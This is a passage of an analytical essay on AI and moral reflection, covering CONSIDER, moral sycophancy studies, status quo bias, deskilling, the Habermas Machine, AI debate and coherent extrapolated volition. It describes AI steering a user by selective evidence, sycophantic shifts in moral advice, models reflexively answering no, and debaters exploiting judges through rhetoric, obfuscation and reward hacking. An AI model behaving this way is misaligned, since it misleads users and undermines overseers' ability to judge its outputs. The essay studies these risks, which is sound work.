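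For Karin, the rule might mean closing her laptop and writing down in her own words why fish matter. This would help users who adopt an AI's confident verdict without thinking, since they would find they had little to write. It would not help much against steering, because a person reflecting alone has no separate committee, and Karin could write an excellent justification from the studies the AI had picked for her. Manipulation by selection happens during discovery, the stage where Rivelli allows AI.

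### An AI built to disagree

One way to counter selection is to give the user an opponent. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot that argues against its user on divisive subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. People often tie their views on these subjects to a group they belong to, and avoid discussing them with opponents for fear of losing friends or reputation. Arguing with a machine removes most of that risk. The project's aim comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even a false one can teach people why they hold their own.

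CONSIDER is not meant to produce agreement, or even moderation. Other researchers have judged chatbots by whether they move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reply that someone whose rating on immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to the chatbot, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to experiments in which chatbots shift people's moral ratings.

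A user first chooses a subject and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct or confirm. A separate agent uses this summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including their core values and the commitments they would not give up. Another agent then argues as the opponent, with instructions to find out where the two sides disagree, for instance about the facts or about which value comes first. Afterwards, the system analyses the transcript and shows the user where the two sides agreed, which moral concerns dominated, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

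Hohnen-Ford and colleagues fix the opponent's profile in advance because an AI that improvises its position tends to drift towards the user's wording and become a weak opponent. This is a clever answer to sycophancy, but nobody yet knows how well it works. They report no trial with ordinary users. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, and their seminar produced a list of risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with the AI because it is less unpleasant than arguing with people, or adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words. They might treat the conversation as a contest or become more entrenched. The opponent might also represent only a narrow range of the views people hold.

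If Karin had used a tool like this during the steered conversations, it could have given her the case against her new belief in one evening. It is less certain that it would have mentioned the missing studies. CONSIDER runs on Llama 3, an older model, and can't search for evidence, so its instructions tell it to be curious about a user's factual claims without necessarily disputing them. That may be adequate for a clash of values over abortion, but Karin's question depends heavily on whether fish feel pain, and a tool that can't look anything up wouldn't correct the most important omissions.

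### Sycophancy in moral advice

An AI can't help people test their views if it shifts its answers towards those views. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They used 200 dilemmas with no obvious right answer, half from everyday life and half about what an AI system should do, in 48,000 scripted conversations with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

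Each script gave one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked the model what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two considerations and whether they came in one message or two. In some conversations, near the start, the simulated user said "I think I should" or "I think I should not". Another model scored every answer from -1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and matched human raters exactly on 86% of a sample. Since the researchers only compared each model with itself, they didn't have to know the right answer to any dilemma.

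The GPT and Gemini models shifted towards the user's opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn a firm yes into a fairly firm no. Claude showed no statistically significant shift. Swapping the order of the two considerations had a more visible effect, reversing the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Models tended to favour whichever consideration came last, but this tendency was significant only when the considerations came in separate messages.

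These conversations lasted five turns at most. If the same thing happens over weeks, the order in which Karin raises her points may be a bigger problem for her than flattery. Her assistant might lean against salmon on the evening she brings up crowded pens and back towards it the next evening, when she mentions the price. She could check by raising the same points in the opposite order in a new conversation.

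An adviser may be right to move somewhat towards the user's opinion, at least if it applies the user's values. If a dilemma sets honesty against loyalty, "I think I should tell her" reveals something about how the user ranks the two. But the models changed their arguments as well as their advice. Once the user had given an opinion, the models were more likely to use language that justified it, in one case apparently so that the user could go ahead with a "clear conscience". Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. A rule against verdicts wouldn't remove it, because an AI that only asks questions can still avoid the ones that would challenge the user's opinion.

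A model's advice can also be too steady. All four models ignored remarks about the weather and changed their advice when the user added a relevant new fact, as they should. Claude's advice changed least, by up to 0.4 points in the everyday dilemmas, compared with 0.66 for the most responsive model. In the dilemmas about AI conduct, it hardly changed when the new fact favoured acting. So the model that best resisted the user's opinion also responded least to relevant facts. Newer models have replaced all four, and the exact figures probably no longer hold. But developers who train models to resist sycophancy should check that the models still change their advice when given a good reason.

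### Preference for what already exists

An AI partner may also hold people back from changes they would endorse. Seth Wynes and colleagues tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. They presented policy trade-offs to chatbots, sometimes as a new plan and sometimes as a plan already in place. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots advised going ahead 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new.

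In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind farms should have to pause their turbines during bird migration, which would cut their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says no. When the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot says to keep it. The paper tested six chatbots on 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, with trade-offs ranging from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers. Little of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so switching to another would probably not have helped much.

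A chatbot with this bias might advise a government against stricter rules for salmon farms, and advise a neighbouring government that already had those rules to keep them. One likely cause is that models learn mostly from historical data. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) reports the concern that models therefore reproduce established views and under-represent more radical ones. But according to ScholarPeer, Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, so Karin's requests for dinner ideas may be safer than a legislator's questions about fish farming.

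PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found a related bias, in which language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models also favoured one answer to yes-or-no questions regardless of the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers no both when the user asks whether to leave the call and help and when the user asks whether to stay on the call.

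A defender of these systems could say that caution about change is often wise, since an existing policy has at least survived some use and repealing it can cause problems. Wynes also thinks a preference for the status quo may be good in areas such as proven medical advice. But such caution would slow changes a person endorses as much as it slows drift, and it doesn't justify contradictory answers about the roommate. Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. An assistant that asks questions could have a similar check built in. If Karin wondered whether to give up salmon, the assistant could ask whether she would start buying it if she never had.

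### Moral deskilling

People who let an AI do their moral thinking may become worse at it. Landes and colleagues take this worry about moral deskilling from the philosopher Shannon Vallor and compare it to losing one's sense of direction by always using satellite navigation. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter much if people gain a more useful skill. Landes and colleagues think moral skill is different because it is valuable in itself and part of being human. Someone who follows good advice without understanding it may act well for years but do no better than before once the adviser is gone.

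*Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more capable. Landes and colleagues conclude that advisers should be Socratic, since users who have to answer questions keep practising.

No trial in these sources has measured whether AI weakens moral skill, but some have measured its effect on other skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get the correct answer by asking. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants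 who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This comparison was not quite fair because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants pass that test. In the second experiment, they tested participants beforehand instead, and the gap shrank. Participants who had been given the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

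How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with, so the difference may not be evidence for Socratic design.

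The 61% also suggests a practical problem for anyone who wants AI to withhold verdicts. These participants were paid the same however many problems they got right, so many of them may have just wanted to finish quickly. But people facing a painful decision about a parent's care may want an answer even more. If a Socratic assistant only ever replies with questions, they can easily open another chatbot that will tell them what to do.

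It is hard to say how far the results apply to moral thinking, because fraction problems have correct answers and the participants used the AI for only ten or fifteen minutes. In a moral version of the experiment, some people would discuss dilemmas with an AI that gives verdicts and others with one that asks questions. Everyone would then work through new dilemmas alone. Researchers would need to score the results without assuming which moral views are right. They could use Tennant and colleagues' method and measure how easily each group's judgments change when the same considerations come in a different order.

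## AI in group deliberation and structured debate

A person who reflects with one AI adviser sees mostly what that adviser shows them. Some people think the best protection against this is hearing from others. If Karin discussed salmon with a fish farmer, an angler and a restaurant owner, one of them would probably mention something her assistant had left out. If she listened to two AI systems argue opposite sides, each would have a reason to point out what the other had omitted. Researchers have built and tested versions of both.

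### The Habermas Machine

Public deliberation is usually slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Experts, patients and advocates took twenty years to work out new rules, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground in minutes. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described and tested the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

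Suppose a council asks Karin and four neighbours whether it should license a new salmon farm. Each of them privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements meant to express what the five have in common. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the statements.

The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. One suitable voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many of the five participants would prefer each. A statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of these victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Near-copies don't split the vote under this rule, which matters because a language model asked for 32 statements will write several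 that are almost the same.

The neighbours then rank the leading statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. Karin might object that "high environmental standards" leaves out the fish. The system drafts and selects new statements based on these criticisms, and the group ranks those too. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

### Results with groups

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a fairly narrow margin over amateur mediators. The criticisms seem to have been more valuable. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one, and groups ranked it above revisions that the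 machine wrote without seeing their criticisms.

People's opinions also shifted. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so reading other views was not enough to bring people together. But in an exploratory analysis, the effect was similar when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be a well-written statement of common ground, whether a person or a machine writes it.

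The researchers repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

### Moral learning or loss of minority views

Greater agreement within a group doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. The others may have understood a dissenter's reasons, or the dissenter may have got tired of being the only one who objected.

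Some of the evidence favours learning as the explanation. The minority side gained members in 20% to 26% of discussions, compared with 29% to 32% for the majority side. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 36%. People who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move that way. Still, opinions on the whole moved towards the majority, and seeing their objections in print may have made it easier for dissenters to give in.

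People sometimes move towards the majority for good reasons rather than through drift. If a neighbour tells Karin that the new farm would replace a dirtier one, she has a good reason to drop her objection. But the majority can be wrong. If four of five Englishmen in 1750 had accepted slavery and the fifth had opposed it, their common ground might have been that owners should be less cruel. The abolitionist's criticisms might have strengthened the wording a little, and no enslaved person would have been there to object. The machine would probably not have gone further than the abolitionist, since 96% of its statements fell within the group's existing range of opinion. Staying within that range limits both how far the machine can steer people and what they can learn from it.

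It is also a little awkward for the machine's defenders that it selects statements because it predicts people will approve of them, much like the politician in Klenk's example who uses sound arguments only because they poll well. But its goal is approval of a statement, not a change in anyone's opinion. The participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticise or reject them. Most would probably accept having changed their minds this way. They might feel differently if they learned that the system had passed over a clear account of their disagreement for a vaguer statement it predicted everyone would like.

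Critics have questioned the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to argue. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. The machine's designers accept part of this criticism. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues described the voting rule as a lever that could amplify minority voices. In work on an earlier version, researchers had tried rules ranging from counting everyone's approval equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. If Karin were that member, the second rule would have chosen whichever statement she disliked least. Someone has to choose the rule, and ordinary participants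 may not know that there is one.

For moral questions, publishing several statements may be better than publishing one. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a population's opinions proportionally. If a fifth of a town shared Karin's view of fish, about a fifth of the statements would express it, and other people could read it and think it over.

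### What mediation leaves out

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed, and the online assembly heard no expert testimony. If all five neighbours wrongly believed that scientists had settled whether fish feel pain, the group statement could repeat the mistake. Tessler and colleagues say that anyone using the system for real decisions should make it part of a larger process, with a carefully chosen and diverse group of participants.

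It may be difficult to recruit a diverse group. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't join, the group loses the members most likely to notice that the mediator is steering it. The neighbours also never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, and Karin may find it harder to dismiss a fish farmer she has met than a paragraph she has read.

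*Habermolt*, by contrast, proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because few have time to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This would bring many more opinions into a discussion. But Karin's representative might encounter an excellent argument that never reaches her. Deliberating through a representative would protect her values from group pressure, but it would also keep the discussion from improving them.

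### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates its proposal with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller didn't have to know about the passport problem or the express service, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", since a liar has to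 defend every part of a false story and an opponent has to find only one flaw in it.

A mathematical example shows why a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Alice's two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add a few figures and check that number.

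Irving and colleagues generalise this result. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, q the question, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements. The first debater has a winning case if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

A debater wins if it can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the opponent replies until the judge accepts. A judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle only the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class and includes every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check, but people do make mistakes.

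### Judges with strong prior beliefs

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reviews early experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. Later experiments used longer debates, and some researchers chose topics on which judges already had firm opinions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the correct one about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to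 60.0% after a session with a single copy.

For factual beliefs, debate helped mostly by keeping people who were already right from changing their answers. Among judges with mainstream views, 9% of debates moved someone from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting mistakes. Judges who were confident and wrong switched to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of single-adviser sessions, though this difference may be due to chance.

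In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known science, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

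The study also tested groups of judges. When the judges in a group voted after a debate, with confident answers given more weight, the group was right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not help, as judges were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after. The discussions lasted at most ten minutes, so longer ones might do better. But these results suggest other people may protect someone's judgment mainly by judging independently. That is less useful for moral reflection, because a vote can improve a group's answer without giving any member a reason to change their mind.

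### Rhetoric

A debater can point out an opponent's false claim but will find it harder to undo the effect of style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early fact meant to bias how readers judged everything after it. They left the other side's speeches and the facts of the case unchanged.

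These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether the suspect was guilty or innocent. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The experiment was too small to show which devices worked. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side that had used one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

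Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that AI judges favoured the second speaker. Designers can avoid the problem by having both sides write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did.

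It is unclear whether debaters will learn such tricks on their own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training made models less likely to please an AI judge without giving better answers. It also cites a study in which debate training made models more accurate but better at exploiting the judge. Human judges have their own weaknesses, and a debater that could adapt its style to Karin might do better than 8.6 points.

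### Arguments too complicated to refute

A dishonest debater can also win by being hard to follow. Suppose one debater tells Karin that fish can't feel pain, and supports this with forty technical claims about nerve cells. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion doesn't follow but unable to say which claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it contradicts the assumption that lies are easy to refute.

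*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory of debate, where the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to defend the truth. The paper's protocols let the honest debater win with a manageable amount, even against a liar who can use vastly more.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with obfuscation more directly by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its argument into parts, and the estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there, so the estimator never has to find the faulty part. An honest estimator can beat any incorrect argument, but a correct argument is sure to succeed only if it is stable, meaning roughly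 that small errors in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. Many moral arguments add up a lot of uncertain considerations, so this protocol might reliably stop bad ones but also reject some good ones.

Improvements in debate protocols may not offset improvements in the AI debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that compared several methods of supervising AI. Debate worked best when the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system was held fixed, but every method worked less well as the system got stronger.

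### Moral questions without an answer key

Most of these debate experiments used questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone might trust debate to tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether people could be talked out of mistaken moral feelings.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that a test of debate on moral questions needs "a source of truth", and suggested two. The first is a case where people are confident about part of the answer. For example, two résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or black should get the same verdict. If a debater can win by exploiting the name, debate has failed. The second is to find two experts who agree, have one argue the opposite, and see who wins. This test could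 show only that debate reproduces what experts already think, which is of little help if the experts share a moral mistake.

Liu and colleagues' method might be more useful because it doesn't require an answer key. Researchers could give judges the same moral debate with and without jargon on one side and see whether the verdicts differ. If the verdicts differed, the judges would be responding to something other than the reasons.

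Debate can help Karin with the factual parts of her question about salmon, such as whether fish feel pain and whether her assistant left out important studies. A debater who wanted to win would have good reason to mention those studies, which makes debate a better remedy for the steered conversations than a filter that checks one message at a time. A debater could also ask why she objects to crowded hens but not to crowded fish. But once the facts are settled, she still has to weigh a salmon's pain against a farm worker's job, and being convinced by one side doesn't show that her values are right.

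Karin may not need to name a winner. The 2018 proposal needs a verdict to train the AI, but someone reflecting can collect the objections and reach a conclusion that neither side argued for, such as eating salmon only from farms that stun their fish. Assigning the debaters' sides would still help. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models debating subjective questions tended to prefer the position that suited the judge over the one they had favoured beforehand. If Karin's debaters could choose their sides, both might argue for what she already thinks.

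### When both debaters share a bias

Irving's résumé example also shows what debate might add to ordinary discussion. A well-meaning group might assess a candidate at length without asking whether the candidate's name had influenced them. A debater could win by raising that question, but only if it thinks to do so and the judge is willing to listen.

In the experiments on COVID-19 and on little-known science, both debaters were copies of the same model, so they probably had the same blind spots. Two such debaters might argue about whether salmon need more room, one citing disease and the other cost, without mentioning how the fish die. Assigning them opposite sides would not reveal an assumption that both sides share. A debater assigned the unpopular view might also argue less effectively, since the 2025 study found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already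 favoured. But arguments against a model's own position got higher quality ratings in the same study, so the disadvantage may not be large.

AI judges seem to correct each other better when a panel uses different models. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models from several companies, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. These figures are for judges rather than debaters, and the mixed panels also had varied personas, but the result suggests that copies of one model are poor at correcting each other.

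A mix of models would still share some biases, because their developers train them on much of the same text. When Wynes and colleagues tested six chatbots for a preference for existing policies, the choice of chatbot made little difference. To find an assumption that every model shares, Karin would probably have to ask people, preferably people who don't usually agree with her or the models.

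## Idealized values and handing moral questions to AI

People who reach their own conclusions through deliberation and debate may reach bad ones, or reach them too late. Some people would instead have AI work out what people would conclude after good reflection, and then act on the answer. Suppose Karin would give up farmed salmon if she read every study on fish pain and thought about it for ten years. An AI that could predict this might leave salmon off her shopping order tonight.

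Idealization means predicting what Karin would value after such reflection. A handoff means letting AI systems make high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, in people's place. The two often go together because an AI that takes over decisions needs a goal, and idealization provides one without anyone having to write down the correct morality first.

### Ideal observers and fully informed selves

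Philosophers used idealization to explain what makes things right or good long before anyone thought of building it into a machine. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer, the model for Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, knows every non-moral fact and can imagine each one vividly. For example, it would know whether a salmon in a crowded pen feels anything and, if so, what.

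In 1986 Peter Railton replaced the impartial observer with an improved version of the person concerned. On this view, something is good for a person if a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want it. For example, Lonnie is a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want water or another clear drink.

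David Sobel and Connie Rosati, writing in the mid-1990s, doubted that a fully informed version of a person could judge what is good for that person. To compare two lives, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences can't be had by someone who remembers other lives. For example, nobody who remembers a hundred other lives can share the experience of a nun who has never doubted her vocation. If the informed self forgets each life before trying the next, the order may affect what it concludes. Rosati added that a being with this capacity might be so unlike the original person that its wishes would have no authority over them. In Sobel's bleakest case, the informed self wants the ordinary person's life to end because it sees that life as most people see life after severe brain damage.

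A reader's comment on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, suggests a remedy for Sobel's case. The improved self should have only the knowledge and skills that the original could gain with enough time, so that it would see the original as misinformed but not hopeless. This might prevent the death wish, but it doesn't answer Rosati's objection, since a thousand years of study could also turn someone into a stranger.

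Facts alone may not be enough either. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but he quickly changed his mind after he had himself waterboarded. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant. So an idealized self seems to need experiences as well as information, and someone has to decide which ones.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

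In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned idealization into a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

To find Fred's volition on harder questions, the AI would start from a detailed model of his mind, perhaps based on a brain scan. It would then predict what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, and that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the murder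 as part of his volition. The AI would extrapolate the volition of every living human in this way, and predict how they would influence one another as they matured together.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which a prediction can be a poor guide. Karin's volition has "spread" if her verdict on fish depends on which book she reads first. Her volition is "muddled" if she would regret both buying the salmon and not buying it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. It is short if she would agree as soon as someone showed her the missing studies, and long if the answer would make no sense to her.

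The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

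He wanted to keep programmers from choosing humanity's morals. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that "the good guys" don't put their own values directly into the AI. To find a fair rule, he asked what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He then tried to follow that advice himself. He also wanted the AI's first task to include working out what people's extrapolated selves would replace it with. Before finishing the paper, he began to worry that his rules about agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

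### When extrapolated values disagree

Some disagreement between people's extrapolated selves would do no harm. In Arbital's example, nearly all of them would object to an AI turning people into paperclips, but they would differ about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent anyone from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with pizza toppings. If it found no agreement on anything, its designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

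Farmed fish are a harder case, because people disagree about whether the fish count and the fish have no vote. Arbital's reasons for leaving other mammals out of the proposal apply equally to fish. If people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated selves will protect the animals. The animals' own extrapolated wishes might be bizarre. And people who don't care about animals would object to a design that settled the matter against them in advance. Arbital predicts that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals would get its way, since most people would gain little from hurting them in a world with superintelligence. That is plausible if an AI can produce salmon meat without using fish, but less so if many people's extrapolated selves treasure traditional fishing villages.

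The designers would also have to decide how much weight to give each person. A commenter on the page lists alternatives to equal votes for everyone alive, such as including all humans who have ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. Each option would have supporters who thought it the fairest.

Even a rule that sounds fair can go badly wrong. One version of the proposal has people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1% of people would love to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as the others' heaven is good. The value of failing to agree is then

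0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand nearly all the world's resources in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason against that starting point, and added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to build the system. Arbital now describes the whole proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

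Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. This could catch a disastrous error, but the judge might mistake moral progress for disaster. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks are appalled by a future with no glorious deaths in battle. Similarly, a judge in 1750 might have rejected a future without slavery.

### Carlsmith's objection

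Fred's mistake about the boxes is easy to correct because he already knows he wants the diamond. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had found idealization attractive, argued that such cases make idealization look easier than it is. Most people have conflicting feelings, habits and principles rather than a settled list of aims that an AI could read off, so the procedure has to turn these into consistent values. Many procedures could do that with different results, and nothing seems to make any one of them the correct one.

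Giving people full information doesn't settle moral questions. Someone who knew everything about salmon and salmon farmers would still have to weigh the interests of one against the other. They would also have an inhuman mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light, can't explain why to the original Carlsmith, and insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be an absurdly serious mistake. It may have seen something precious, or it may have gone mad by the original Carlsmith's standards.

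An AI could instead ask people which procedure they prefer, but many have never thought about it or would give conflicting answers. It also isn't obvious why a preference about how to reflect should overrule a preference about fish. Asking which procedure they would prefer after idealization is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. The resulting person's approval doesn't show that the procedure is good either, because a brainwashed person may approve of brainwashing.

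### Two verdicts on farmed fish

Suppose scientists have established that salmon feel pain, though less than hens do, and that crowded pens cause a good deal of it. Two AI systems simulate Karin's reflection using these facts, and neither tells her anything false or leaves anything out.

One system checks Karin's moral views for consistency. It lists the general principles she accepts and her judgments about particular cases. When they conflict, it keeps the principle unless the simulated Karin can name a relevant difference. Karin thinks it is wrong to cause an animal pain just to save money, and she refuses to buy eggs from caged hens. The simulated Karin can't say why a hen's pain should matter but a salmon's should not, so the system drops her indifference to fish and concludes that she should stop buying farmed salmon.

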